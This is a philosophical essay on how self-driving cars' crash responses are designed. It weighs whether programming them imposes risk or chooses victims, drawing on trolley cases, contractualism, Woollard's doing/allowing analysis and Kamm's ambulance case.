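# Programming Crash Responses for Self-Driving Cars: Imposing Risk or Choosing Victims

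## What is decided before a crash, and by whom

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Waymo, an American company, runs a taxi service with such cars, which have driven more than 200 million miles according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Over distances like that, some collisions are bound to happen. The cars are heavy and fast, they share the road with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and human drivers, and they cannot always stop in time. Nyholm's *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018) compares the belief that nobody need plan for crashes with the belief that the Titanic needed no lifeboats. Handing control to a human at the last second often won't help, because people react too slowly.

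A self-driving car's crash response is what it does when a collision is likely or unavoidable. The response may follow from an explicit rule or be a by-product of how the car drives in general. Either way, engineers, companies and lawmakers settle it at design time, and the car later applies it to whoever is there when the crash happens. Philosophers have often approached the subject through trolley cases, thought experiments about turning a runaway tram away from five people and towards one. But the gap between design and crash raises the separate question of whether the people who settled the response chose whom to kill or managed a danger that everyone on the road shares.

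### How a car comes to have a crash response

According to Waymo, its perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which times reflected laser pulses) into a picture of the car's surroundings and labels objects as pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and so on. The prediction software generates a set of paths each object might take next. The planning software then chooses the car's own trajectory, meaning its lane, speed and steering.

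Waymo has also built a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Independent collision-avoidance systems can also slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond. Even this emergency braking is a crash response, because a car that brakes hard in its own lane leaves the risk with whoever is in front of it and whoever follows too closely.

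Some of Waymo's competitors rely on a single "end-to-end" system that turns camera images into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, objects to this approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A car with such a system still has a crash response, but it is hard for an outsider to identify which part of the system determines it.

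Engineers train most of this behaviour rather than writing it by hand. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training in simulation, where the driving software receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) describes the mathematics she thinks such cars most likely use, a partially observed Markov decision process. In this model, the car never knows the full state of the world and instead has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states. A policy maps each belief to an action, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward over time, with later rewards discounted. On this account, the car makes a series of small choices before a crash, all based on probabilities, rather than a single dramatic one, and engineers influence these choices through what they reward.

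Engineers can determine how a car responds in a crash by setting penalties without thinking about victims. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the planner adds up probability times penalty for each path and picks the path with the lowest total. The penalty is 100 for hitting a person and 25 for leaving the lane. A pedestrian steps out. Braking straight ahead carries a 30 per cent chance of hitting her, which scores 30. Swerving onto the verge carries a 10 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist, which scores 35 with the lane penalty, so the car brakes straight ahead. If the engineers had set the lane penalty at 15, perhaps because passengers found the car too timid around parked vans, swerving would have scored 25 and the car would have gone towards the cyclist.

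A self-driving car trained without crash data will still respond in some way when a crash is unavoidable. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers on one team. One wants plenty of training data on unavoidable accidents, because what the car does in them matters so much. Her colleague wants none, because such accidents are rare and training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even cause more accidents. Suppose the colleague is right, and both want to save as many lives as possible. In a narrow range of cases, a car trained without the data might veer into five people rather than one. Basl and Behrends hold that the programmers would still have applied their principle correctly, because fewer people die overall.

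I find nothing in that argument that relieves designers of the ethical choice; it moves the choice to the training data.

When a car learns its behaviour from training data, its designers still make an ethical choice through the data they use. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) reaches the compatible view that the values that should guide a directly programmed car should also, as far as possible, guide the design of a car whose behaviour engineers shape less directly.

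### Who acts, and when

The programmer sets the objectives, the penalties and the mix of training data. Roff doubts how far this influence extends, since the car will act away from its developers and in situations they could not foresee. She still thinks it makes sense to question engineers about the objectives they chose, but that it is absurd to give the car a duty not to kill. Patrick Lin, a philosopher she quotes, is harsher on designers, arguing that they bear more responsibility for bad outcomes because they have time to get it right.

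The company decides when the software is good enough for the road. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria and a governance structure for that decision. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the company's tests, which compares the car with a model of a human driver in conflicts that someone else started, and counts both collisions and those that cause injury. Waymo can make the test stricter by giving the model driver a faster reaction. Whoever sets that reaction time helps decide how many collisions the company will accept, with no particular victim in mind.

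Regulators and legislatures decide which cars may drive, and they can prohibit some crash responses. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed prohibiting responses that distinguish between people by age or sex. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen cites Johannes Himmelreich's observation that regulating these cars requires political choices, whereas trolley cases concern individual morality.

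Writers disagree about whether the owner should have a say. Jason Millar, whose view Nyholm reports, thinks a car should act as a proxy for its owner's ethical outlook, and Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues would fit cars with an "ethical knob" for the owner to set. An essay on Robohub, a robotics site, compares designers who decide for the owner to doctors who override a patient's autonomy. Lin thinks letting owners choose is a terrible idea, because some people might choose on racist grounds. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that everyone has a self-interested reason to want the same settings in every car. Nyholm wonders about a compromise in which owners could choose, within fixed limits, to be more altruistic than the rules require.

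The car acts last, when it may have detected particular people and estimated the probability of hitting them on each path. No programmer has seen these people, and nobody can revise the response in the second before impact, so the response is a kind of precommitment. As Kauppinen puts it, those who program the car exercise their agency before the emergency.

### Imposing a risk and choosing victims

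Imposing a risk means exposing others to a chance of harm without aiming to harm any of them, as anyone who drives to work does. Choosing victims means deciding which of several people will be harmed, whether by name, by description, or by a rule that picks them out. Nyholm mentions the choice between hitting a motorcyclist with a helmet and one without. A rule to hit the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive, picks out one rider over the other without naming him.

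An identified person is someone whom others can single out as the one who will be harmed. Particular people will also die on the roads next year, but today they are unknown members of a group. How much this difference matters depends on whether one judges ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows whom the car will hit, or ex post, by what happens to the people who turn out to be there.

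*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) uses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick to distinguish imposing a risk from choosing victims. The paper is about contractualism, the view that an action is right only if one can justify it to every person. In the case, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. The first saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about a thousand will die. With the third, exactly a thousand children will die, and doctors can already identify them from their genes.

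Judged ex ante, by each child's prospects, no child has much of a complaint against the gamble. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the gamble is worth 9.99 to each child and the paralysing vaccine 8. Frick therefore ranks the gamble first and the vaccine with named victims last. Judged ex post, by outcomes, the paralysing vaccine is best, because the gamble is almost certain to leave at least one child dead and that child's complaint outweighs anyone's complaint about a paralysed leg. Frick replies that this reasoning treats knowing that someone will die as the same as knowing that a particular person will die.

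Rüger doubts that the difference can bear so much weight. Suppose the doctors have tested every child and then lose the records. Frick's view now permits the third vaccine. Recover the records and it forbids it again, though nothing about the vaccine has changed. The resemblance to a car is fairly close, since a pedestrian whom the sensors pick out half a second before impact is in much the position of a child whose name has come back from the database. (At design time, though, no test has fixed who she is.)

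In a starker case from Rüger, a villain will either kill one of twenty-six hostages or permanently disfigure the other twenty-five, leaving each of them with a score of 9.5. If everyone can see who would die, contractualists would save her. If the hostages are hidden in opaque boxes, each one's expected score is higher if the villain kills (about 9.62 against 9.52), so the ex ante view favors letting one die. Francis objects that the ex ante view gives identified victims an implausible degree of priority and that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons.

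A car's sensors do not always establish whether anyone is there. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares firing a revolver with one round in its six chambers at a person with destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of holding someone. Both carry the same chance of a death. Zameska argues that an ex post contractualist must destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists, while the box may be empty, in which case nobody is owed a justification. A planner that multiplies probability by penalty would not make this distinction between a pedestrian in plain view and a child who may be standing behind a van.

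Moral philosophers also distinguish doing harm from allowing it, as pushing someone into a river differs from failing to pull him out. They also distinguish intending harm from foreseeing it as a side effect. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard raises the possibility that both distinctions matter for these cars, alongside the amount of harm. Intention is easier to apply than the distinction between doing and allowing. An engineer who programs a car to brake in its lane foresees that it will sometimes hit the person ahead, but the plan does not depend on hitting anyone. A rule that used a pedestrian's body to cushion the passenger would work only if the pedestrian were there. It is less clear whether a car that stays on course does harm or allows it. The car may seem only to fail to save the person ahead, yet its makers put it on the road and decided that it would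 stay on course. In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), Woollard argues that differences between human and driverless cases affect both how such distinctions apply and how much they matter.

### Ten deaths a year

In an invented example, a company runs a large fleet in a region of 20 million people. When a collision is unavoidable, every car brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane. The company expects about ten deaths a year under this rule, and about fifteen under its best alternative, which allows swerving. In January, nobody can say who will die. If the deaths are independent of one another, the chance of a year without any is about one in 22,000.

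One reader calls this risk management. If the danger falls evenly, each inhabitant has a one in two million chance of dying this way in a year, against about one in 1.3 million under the swerving rule. The company can therefore justify its choice to each person, including those who later die, as the best one for them when it was made. It targeted nobody and would welcome a year without deaths. Speed limits and bridge designs also lead to deaths without anyone choosing the victims. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) warns that if objections may rest on actual outcomes, the risks of most public policy become difficult to justify.

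Another reader calls it ten killings. The company knew roughly how many people would die, so not knowing who they would be is a weak excuse. It could have programmed the cars differently, and each death happened because a car worked as designed. Some of the ten would have lived under the swerving rule, and it is hard to see how the figure of one in two million helps them. The opposing view also has a problem, since according to the same 2012 paper, it is unclear how counting only expected outcomes differs from adding up costs and benefits.

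These readers can agree on every number, but the strength of their arguments depends largely on whether the risk falls evenly. Suppose eight of the ten people killed each year are cyclists, and the region has 400,000 cyclists. A cyclist's yearly risk is then one in 50,000, and the braking rule may leave cyclists worse off than the swerving rule would. The company could no longer say that it had done the best for everyone, and the critic who calls the deaths killings could identify a group that bears most of them, though still not a particular person.

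## The swerving car and the runaway trolley

A self-driving car comes round a bend and cannot stop in time to avoid five people in the road. It will hit them unless it swerves, in which case it will hit one person standing at the side of the road. Newspapers and philosophers have discussed examples like this since about 2015 because they resemble thought experiments in which somebody clearly decides who will die. If the resemblance holds, whoever programs the car to swerve also seems to decide who will die.

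### The trolley cases

Philippa Foot published the original case in 1967. A trolley's brakes fail, and its driver can either carry on and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think the driver may steer, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) sets out Foot's explanation. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so killing one is better than killing five. A surgeon who refuses to operate kills nobody but fails to help five people, and Foot held that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help.

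In Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1976 version, a bystander can pull a switch to turn the trolley away from the five, but it will then kill one other person. If he does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, so Foot's reasoning suggests that he should leave the switch alone. Yet most people think he may pull it. In the footbridge case, he can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, and most people think that would be wrong.

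In the strict sense, the "trolley problem" is the puzzle these verdicts create. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, adopts Frances Kamm's definition of it as the question of why some people, using some methods, may kill a smaller number to save a larger one when others, using other methods, may not. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, uses the term more widely for any use of idealised cases to find out which features of an act matter morally.

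Kamm's own answer is the Principle of Permissible Harm. Killing one person may be justified if the same event kills him and saves the others, but not if harming him is merely a means of saving them. Turning the trolley both saves the five and kills the one, whereas pushing the man off the bridge uses him to stop the trolley. On this principle the car may swerve, because turning away from the five is what saves them, and it would save them even if nobody were on the verge.

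### Known outcomes and probabilities

The bystander knows exactly what the switch will do, whereas a car's software has only estimates of what will happen. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids raised this objection to the comparison in 2016, as did the transport researcher Noah Goodall. Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known facts.

Suppose each of the five has a 30 per cent chance of dying if the car stays on course, since some may jump clear, and the person on the verge has a 60 per cent chance if it swerves. Staying then means 1.5 expected deaths and swerving means 0.6. But if steering into someone is three times as bad as failing to steer away, swerving scores 1.8 against 1.5 for staying, and the car should stay on course. Better sensors could improve the estimates of 30 and 60 per cent, but not the factor of three, which is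 a moral judgement.

Keeling makes this reply in general terms. The standard rule for decisions under risk is to pick the act with the highest sum of cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ), which resembles a planner's sum of probability times penalty. Here cr(ωᵢ) is the agent's degree of belief that the possible world ωᵢ is the actual one, xᵢ is the outcome of the act in that world, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of that outcome. Keeling counts how an outcome came about as part of the outcome, so u can assign different values to the car killing a person and the car allowing a person to die. He argues that trolley cases help only with u. That is still substantial help, because nobody can calculate expected value before settling what is valuable.

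This shows that trolley cases remain relevant when there is risk, but risk might still matter in other ways. The formula values each possible world separately and then adds up the results. Someone who judges ex ante instead considers the prospects an act gives each person, which depend on all the possible worlds together. On this view, a 60 per cent chance of killing someone is not simply 60 per cent as bad as killing them. Trolley cases offer little help in judging such risks, because everyone on the tracks faces either certain death or no danger.

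### One bystander and many designers

The bystander acts alone and within seconds, whereas engineers, managers and regulators take years to settle a swerve rule that covers every such crash. Suppose that each road user is equally likely to be any of the six people involved. Anyone in such a crash then has a five in six chance of being hit if cars stay on course, and a one in six chance if they swerve. Everyone therefore has a reason to want the swerve rule in advance, including whoever later turns out to be standing on the verge. The bystander cannot offer this justification to the person on the side track, whose position is already fixed.

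This is probably the best argument for calling a swerve rule risk management, but like the defence of the braking rule, it depends on the risk being spread evenly. The same reasoning would support a policy of killing healthy patients for their organs, provided each of us is more likely to need an organ than to be killed for one. Hardly anyone accepts that policy, so improving everyone's prospects cannot be enough to justify a rule.

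Designers also have options that the trolley cases leave out. The philosopher Allen Wood, as Nyholm reports, thinks that the only real moral issue in many of these cases is how anyone let the situation arise. A car's engineers can address this in advance by making the car take the bend more slowly, so that it seldom meets five people it cannot avoid.

Himmelreich contrasts individual morality with political choice because people disagree about moral principles. He argues that a rule for cars must therefore be a compromise that most people can accept. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. If the public settled on an immoral rule, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. He adds that the case for criminalising theft and murder is partly moral, and the public readily accepts those laws.

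Part of Keeling's reply may not address Himmelreich's view, because Keeling uses "social choice" as economists do, to mean a procedure that turns everyone's preferences into a single ranking. According to Nyholm, Himmelreich means something closer to democratic deliberation in search of common ground. That deliberation could include moral arguments, even ones based on trolley cases, in which case the two disagree less than they seem to.

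### Responsibility

Nyholm observes that when teachers present the trolley problem, a student often asks whether the person who pushes the man would go to prison. Teachers usually reply that the class should leave responsibility aside and consider only what is right. Nobody can do that with real crashes, and people asked who was responsible as soon as cars from Google, Tesla and Uber began to have collisions. Trolley cases also involve people who are, by stipulation, equally blameless, while road users often differ in how much they are to blame.

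Keeling replies that further considerations do not cancel the ones that trolley cases reveal. If it matters whether a car kills someone or allows a death, it still matters when the manufacturer also has special duties to its passengers. He concludes that trolley cases can provide part of the answer but not all of it.

This is mostly right, though a consideration can lose its force in a new setting. A promise is normally a reason to act, but not if it was made at gunpoint. Keeling allows for this when he says that the distinction between doing and allowing carries over to real crashes unless there is good reason to think it works radically differently there. Woollard's argument about machines may provide such a reason.

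### Doing harm through a machine

Woollard begins with a human driver, Bob, who has been bitten by a poisonous snake and will die unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear the road only by pushing the boulder down a slope, where it will crush a trapped man called Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late. It seems wrong for Bob to push the boulder in the first version, but permissible for him to drive on in the second.

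On her account, Bob does harm in the first version because an unbroken chain of facts runs from his behaviour to the death: he pushes the boulder, and it rolls and hits Victor. In the second, his only connection with the death is that his car was not in the way. This negative fact about something that belongs to him is a condition of the death rather than a step towards it.

She argues that the distinction matters because people's bodies and possessions belong to them. A laptop is not really yours if anyone may use it at any time, or if you must type up strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it would harm you. People therefore need constraints against doing harm, which protect what is theirs from interference, and permissions to allow harm, which protect them from demands to put it at others' service.

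The body of the person on the roadside belongs to her, no matter what hits it. But lightning doesn't violate anyone's rights when it strikes, and a driverless car falls somewhere between lightning and a human driver. Brian Talbot and two colleagues think such machines are closer to natural disasters, because the machines are not conscious and so, in the three writers' view, have no beliefs or desires to act on. Christian List thinks that a driverless car does have beliefs and desires, and that engineers could build one capable of moral judgment.

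Woollard need not settle that dispute, because people can do harm through objects. She takes a case from Warren Quinn, in which a man is on a train that is carrying him to rescue five people. He sees someone on the track and could pull the cord, but stopping would cost the five their lives. Quinn holds that if he lets the train run on he does harm, because he controls the train and intends it to continue. Woollard finds this explanation wrong in both directions:

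- Someone watches a log roll towards an enemy and could easily block it, but wants the enemy hurt and does nothing. This person has control and the intention, yet only allows the harm.
- A driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian is too frightened to swerve. She intends nothing, yet she does harm.

Woollard suggests that the driver does harm because people treat a car under someone's control as an extension of that person's body. A human driver who stays on course therefore kills the five, even if he freezes at the wheel. He is like Foot's trolley driver, who kills somebody either way.

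Nobody stands in quite this relation to a driverless car. Woollard thinks there may not yet be a correct answer about who, if anyone, counts as doing what the car does. Society may need a convention that either identifies the car with a human agent or treats the car as an agent even if it is not one. The choice affects whether the car should swerve. If the manufacturer acts through the car, it kills five people by staying on course and one by swerving, so Foot's reasoning favours swerving. If staying on course only allows five deaths, while swerving kills the person on the verge, the case is closer to the surgeon's.

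Woollard rules out treating the car as a natural force like the weather. She imagines a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The passenger will die if the car stops, but continuing will crush the pedestrian. The car must stop, and the simplest explanation is that driving over the pedestrian would be doing harm.

The permission to allow harm changes more when cars drive themselves. Keeling describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, in which case the crowd dies, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which kills him but deflects the skid. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard asks who would bear this demand if the car is empty. The car has no body whose use matters to it. Its programmers must write some response, and programming it to accelerate need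 not be more demanding for them than programming it to brake. If people agreed that intervening was permissible and the law protected those involved from liability, a state could require empty cars to minimise deaths as a condition of using the road. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible.

Woollard argues that the problem changes when the car has passengers. They don't have to do anything, but the car carries them into danger, so they need a constraint against harming them more than a permission to refuse help.

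This narrows the dispute about the five people and the one. If the car is empty, nobody can defend staying on course by saying that swerving is too much to ask of a driver. The remaining moral objection to swerving is that the person on the verge has a claim not to be hit. Conventions about who acts through the car may change how strong that claim looks, but lawmakers who write those conventions can hardly cite the resulting distinction as an independent reason for their rule. Woollard accepts much of this, and suggests that society may be negotiating new moral distinctions rather than discovering how the old ones apply.

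### Whether the crash has to happen

Himmelreich doubts that a car could ever face this choice. A car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision can probably avoid the dilemma, and one moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose.

Rough arithmetic supports him at town speeds. Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and accelerate sideways at 5. At 50 kilometres an hour, it stops in about 12 metres. Moving 3.5 metres sideways, about a lane's width, takes about 1.2 seconds, during which the car travels 16 metres. So if it has room to steer around the five, it also has room to stop. At 100 kilometres an hour, it needs about 48 metres to stop but only 33 to change lanes, so if people appear 40 metres ahead, it can't stop in time but can still swerve. Groups of five pedestrians are rarer on such fast roads, but the car could face the same choice with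 other vehicles, which are common there. Rebecca Davnall argues that a car in working order should simply brake hard whenever something appears within its stopping distance.

Keeling grants for the sake of argument that the dilemma never occurs, but denies that this matters. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law accurately relates the pressure, volume and temperature of many real gases. Similarly, a trolley case can show how one feature of an act affects whether the act is permissible, and real acts may share that feature.

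He applies this to a claim by Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. If only harm mattered, he argues, the surgeon would have to kill the patient. The argument works against anyone who believes that only harm matters, but calling harm avoidance the "main safety goal" is a weaker claim, which an engineer could accept without approving of the surgeon.

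Trolley cases may also seem useless to engineers who train a car's behaviour instead of writing rules for it. Keeling partly agrees, and thinks the objection is decisive against algorithms like Derek Leben's, because a car may not know how many people are present, let alone their chances of survival. Leben's algorithm compares everyone's chance of survival under each option and picks the option with the highest minimum. With the numbers used above, each of the five has a 70 per cent chance of survival if the car stays on course, while the person on the verge has a 40 per cent chance if it swerves. The algorithm would therefore keep the car on course, although more people would be expected to die.

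He answers by distinguishing a method for making decisions from an account of what makes an act right. A utilitarian can believe that the best act is the one with the best results without wanting people to calculate results before every act. Likewise, trolley cases can help engineers and others judge a design without serving as instructions for the car. Woollard finds this convincing but adds that the answers to human cases cannot simply be applied to self-driving cars.

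On a more pessimistic reading, the trolley literature offers engineers less guidance. After more than half a century, philosophers have not found a single principle that most of them accept as explaining the verdicts. Some of the verdicts are also hard to take seriously as moral evidence. Most people condemn pushing the man off the footbridge, but Joshua Greene found that a majority would accept dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. Kamm's principle forbids both, since both use the man to stop the trolley. If intuitions about trolleys depend on details like these, intuitions about swerving cars deserve no more trust. On this reading, engineers should start from general judgments, such as that killing fewer people is better than killing more, and give little weight to gut reactions to particular crashes.

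General judgments may themselves summarize reactions to cases, but they draw on many kinds of case, and the doubt here concerns only a small group of them. Some researchers still give reactions to traffic cases a larger role. *Goodness behind a wheel*, for example, describes a "hybrid" method that combines laypeople's moral intuitions with expert judgment.

### Whether a crash program is a targeting program

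The largest collection of such reactions comes from the Moral Machine, an online survey by MIT researchers about dilemmas for self-driving cars. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reports that the survey gathered data from 1.3 million respondents in 233 countries and territories, and presented each with 13 dilemmas. These varied the number of potential victims, their age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the pedestrians were obeying the law.

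Nyholm reports that the answers differed between countries, for example on whether to spare the young before the old. The same team found that people wanted other people's cars to minimise overall harm but their own car to protect its occupants. The researchers argue that such surveys may be morally necessary. Self-driving cars might eventually save many lives, but only if the public uses them, and people may refuse cars whose crash responses they find unacceptable.

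The philosopher John Harris replied sharply that societies should decide matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, and that reactions to cartoons are no substitute. He also objects to the idea of a car "targeting" some people rather than others, because it suggests that machines may judge who lives and even condemn people to death.

Patrick Lin had made a similar charge in 2014. In a passage quoted in Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*, he wrote that programming a car to hit one kind of object rather than another "seems an awful lot like a targeting algorithm" for a military weapon. In his example, a car must hit one of two vehicles, and its makers, wanting to minimise harm to others, would have it hit the heavier vehicle with the better safety record, such as a Volvo. In a longer extract in Afflictor's *This Takes The Robot-Car Industry Down Legally And Morally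 Dangerous Paths*, Lin concedes that the harm may be unintended but thinks the program would still discriminate deliberately and systematically against large vehicles.

Targeted killing in the military sense normally involves a selected person and an intended death. The rule that sends the car towards the one person instead of the five involves no intended death, because the swerve fully succeeds if the person on the verge leaps clear, whereas a sniper fails if the target escapes.

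Whether the swerve rule selects a victim is harder to judge. At design time, the rule doesn't identify anyone by name or trait. It only instructs the car to take the path with fewer people on it, and the person the car hits would have benefited from the same rule if she had been one of the five. At the moment of the crash, however, the sensors have located her and the car steers at her. She could still be a target even though nobody knew who she would be when the engineers wrote the rule. The maker of a landmine doesn't know who will step on it either, and that is no defence. The mine differs from the swerve rule because its maker wants it to injure whoever steps on it.

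Lin's Volvo rule involves more selection, since it picks out the same group of owners in crash after crash and penalizes them for having bought a safe car. It involves no intended death, because the car is programmed to hit the Volvo on the grounds that its occupants are likely to survive. A rule that hits three grandfathers to spare four toddlers doesn't aim at the grandfathers' deaths either, so the trouble with an age-based rule must be how it selects people. Harris's complaint about machines that judge who lives applies much more clearly to an age-based rule than to one that considers only the number of people.

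Accelerating into Keeling's motorcyclist comes closest to targeting. The car would select him for where his body is, and the plan would fail unless the car hit him. Strictly speaking, the plan requires the impact and not his death. But the man on the footbridge need not die either, as long as he stops the trolley, and hardly anyone thinks that excuses pushing him. As with a rule that uses a pedestrian's body as a cushion, the better test is whether the plan depends on hitting someone. The rule to swerve towards the one person doesn't depend on hitting him, but a program that accelerated into the motorcyclist would, even if the car were empty and the whole crowd survived.

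## The ambulance that is programmed not to brake

An ambulance is taking dying patients to hospital when a pedestrian appears in its path. The patients will die if it stops, but driving on will kill the pedestrian. A program that keeps the ambulance moving is hard to approve of, even though it doesn't target her in the way that a program for accelerating into a motorcyclist would target the rider. Saving the patients doesn't depend on hitting her, since they would do at least as well on an empty road.

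Frances Kamm imagined an ambulance like this in the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996), about twenty years before newspapers took up self-driving car crashes. As Nyholm describes the case, the ambulance must be set in advance either always to put speed first, even if that means running into pedestrians, or never to do so. Kamm asked whether anything could ever justify the first setting. The case tests the claim that a killing can become acceptable because people settled on the rule behind it earlier, when the rule improved everyone's chances. This claim often comes up in debates about self-driving cars, including in the German ethics commission's 2017 appeal to everyone's prior interest.

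Kamm herself warns against applying such cases directly to real traffic. In *The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem* (2020), which Nyholm summarises, she argues that someone who is to blame for a dangerous situation may be more liable to bear the harm. She also thinks many of the dilemmas people invent for cars have little to do with the trolley problem, because philosophers designed the trolley cases to isolate particular moral distinctions. The ambulance case also leaves out fault, but that is useful here. Since the pedestrian has done nothing wrong, only the patients' need or the advance decision could make killing her acceptable.

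### Five deaths or one

The figures in this example are invented. In a town of 10,000 people, five patients die each year because ambulances stop for people in the road. The council can fit a device that keeps an ambulance moving whenever it has a dying patient aboard. With the device, those five survive, but the ambulances kill one pedestrian a year. If all residents share these risks equally, the device cuts each person's yearly risk of dying in one of these ways from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, or from about 2.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent over fifty years.

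However, residents are unlikely to be equally exposed to the ambulances. Suppose anyone may fall ill, but only 2,000 people walk where the ambulances drive. Their risk with the device is 1 in 2,000, the same as without it. If only 1,000 people walk there, the device doubles their risk to 1 in 1,000 and removes the risk for everyone else. The town still saves four lives a year, but the council can no longer tell the walkers that the device is good for them.

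A day visitor has even less reason to welcome this programming, because she is exposed to the ambulances but will seldom need one. Kamm (2016) gives a wartime parallel in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*. A country may not turn a missile that will kill a hundred of its civilians towards a neutral country, even if only twenty people would die there.

The same totals could also arise on two very different roads. On a busy street, somebody gets in an ambulance's way fifty times a year. Braking lowers the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points each time, which adds up to five deaths. If the ambulance keeps going, the pedestrian fails to jump clear 2 per cent of the time, which adds up to one death. In a narrow lane, an ambulance carrying five patients meets one trapped person each year, and it must either stop and lose all five or drive over her. A resident who looks only at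 her own yearly risk can't tell the street from the lane, because in both places not braking lowers that risk from 5 to 1 in 10,000.

On the busy street, the device goes somewhat further than ambulances already do when they speed through red lights with their sirens on. It exposes each pedestrian to a small risk to spare a patient a larger one. But the council could do better if the sensors can recognise the one person in fifty who won't get clear, because the ambulance could then brake for her alone. That would lower one patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so the expected toll would drop to a tenth of a death a year. Selective braking isn't possible in the lane, because everyone the ambulance meets there is trapped.

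### Killing on the way to a rescue

Woollard thinks a car taking someone to hospital must stop for a trapped pedestrian, a case she calls a version of one discussed by Kamm. Her car is also in a lane, but it has only one passenger. If everyone is equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian, a rule of driving on improves nobody's chances, so nobody has a reason to agree to it in advance. Her verdict doesn't settle whether five passengers would make a difference.

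Philippa Foot's distinction between killing and failing to help suggests that they would not. The ambulance's patients are dying of their illnesses, so the driver would fail to save five people by stopping but would kill one by continuing. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, recounts a case of Foot's that is closer to the ambulance. A doctor can save five patients with a gas that will also kill a bystander who cannot be moved. The bystander's death is only a side effect, yet Foot thought the doctor must not use the gas, and Kamm agrees.

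Kamm rests the verdict on her Principle of Permissible Harm instead. The five people's safety consists in the trolley's moving away, but the gas has to cause the patients' recovery, and something that merely causes a rescue may not itself kill a bystander. For the same reason, she rules out a bomb that stops the trolley but kills someone with a flying piece. The ambulance's journey seems impermissible on the same grounds, since it brings the patients to their treatment and crushes the pedestrian on the way. By 2016 Kamm was less sure where to draw the line. She suspected that a doctor might be permitted to use a harmless gas even if it disturbed germs already in the building and the germs killed someone. If so, it might be acceptable for an ambulance to speed past a building and shake loose a roof tile that kills someone, even though it would not be acceptable for it to drive over that person.

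Another argument in *Morality, Mortality*, which Kamm returns to in 2013, bears even more directly on the ambulance. A trolley is about to block the path a bystander needs to reach five people and save them from some other danger. He can keep the path clear only by turning the trolley towards one person. Kamm thinks he may not do so, although he would be permitted to turn the trolley if it were heading for the five themselves. On her view, it is sometimes permissible to kill by turning a threat away from people, but not in order to preserve the means of rescuing them. An ambulance's road to the hospital is such a means.

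### What everyone would have accepted beforehand

Judith Jarvis Thomson offered an argument that might avoid these distinctions. In *The Realm of Rights*, as Kamm reports, she considers the people on the tracks before any of them knows whether he will be among the five or alone. At that point, a rule of turning the trolley gives each the best chance of survival. If the townspeople are equally exposed to the risk, they are in the same position before the council fits the device, so a year earlier even the woman in the lane would have wanted ambulances to drive on.

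If the town held a referendum and the pedestrian voted for the device, she would have given real consent, but people can normally withdraw their consent to what others do to their bodies. A patient who has signed the form for an operation may still refuse it on the morning, and a woman in the road shouting at an ambulance to stop has clearly withdrawn her consent. Ulysses may be an exception, because he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. But his order protected his own life against temporary madness, whereas holding the pedestrian to her vote protects other people, and wanting the ambulance to stop is not mad. She might also have voted against the device, or been too young to vote.

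If there was no referendum, the council can claim only that the pedestrian would have agreed. Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, before he learned what it was worth, but nobody can make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. Similarly, the pedestrian would have agreed before she knew that she would be the one in the road.

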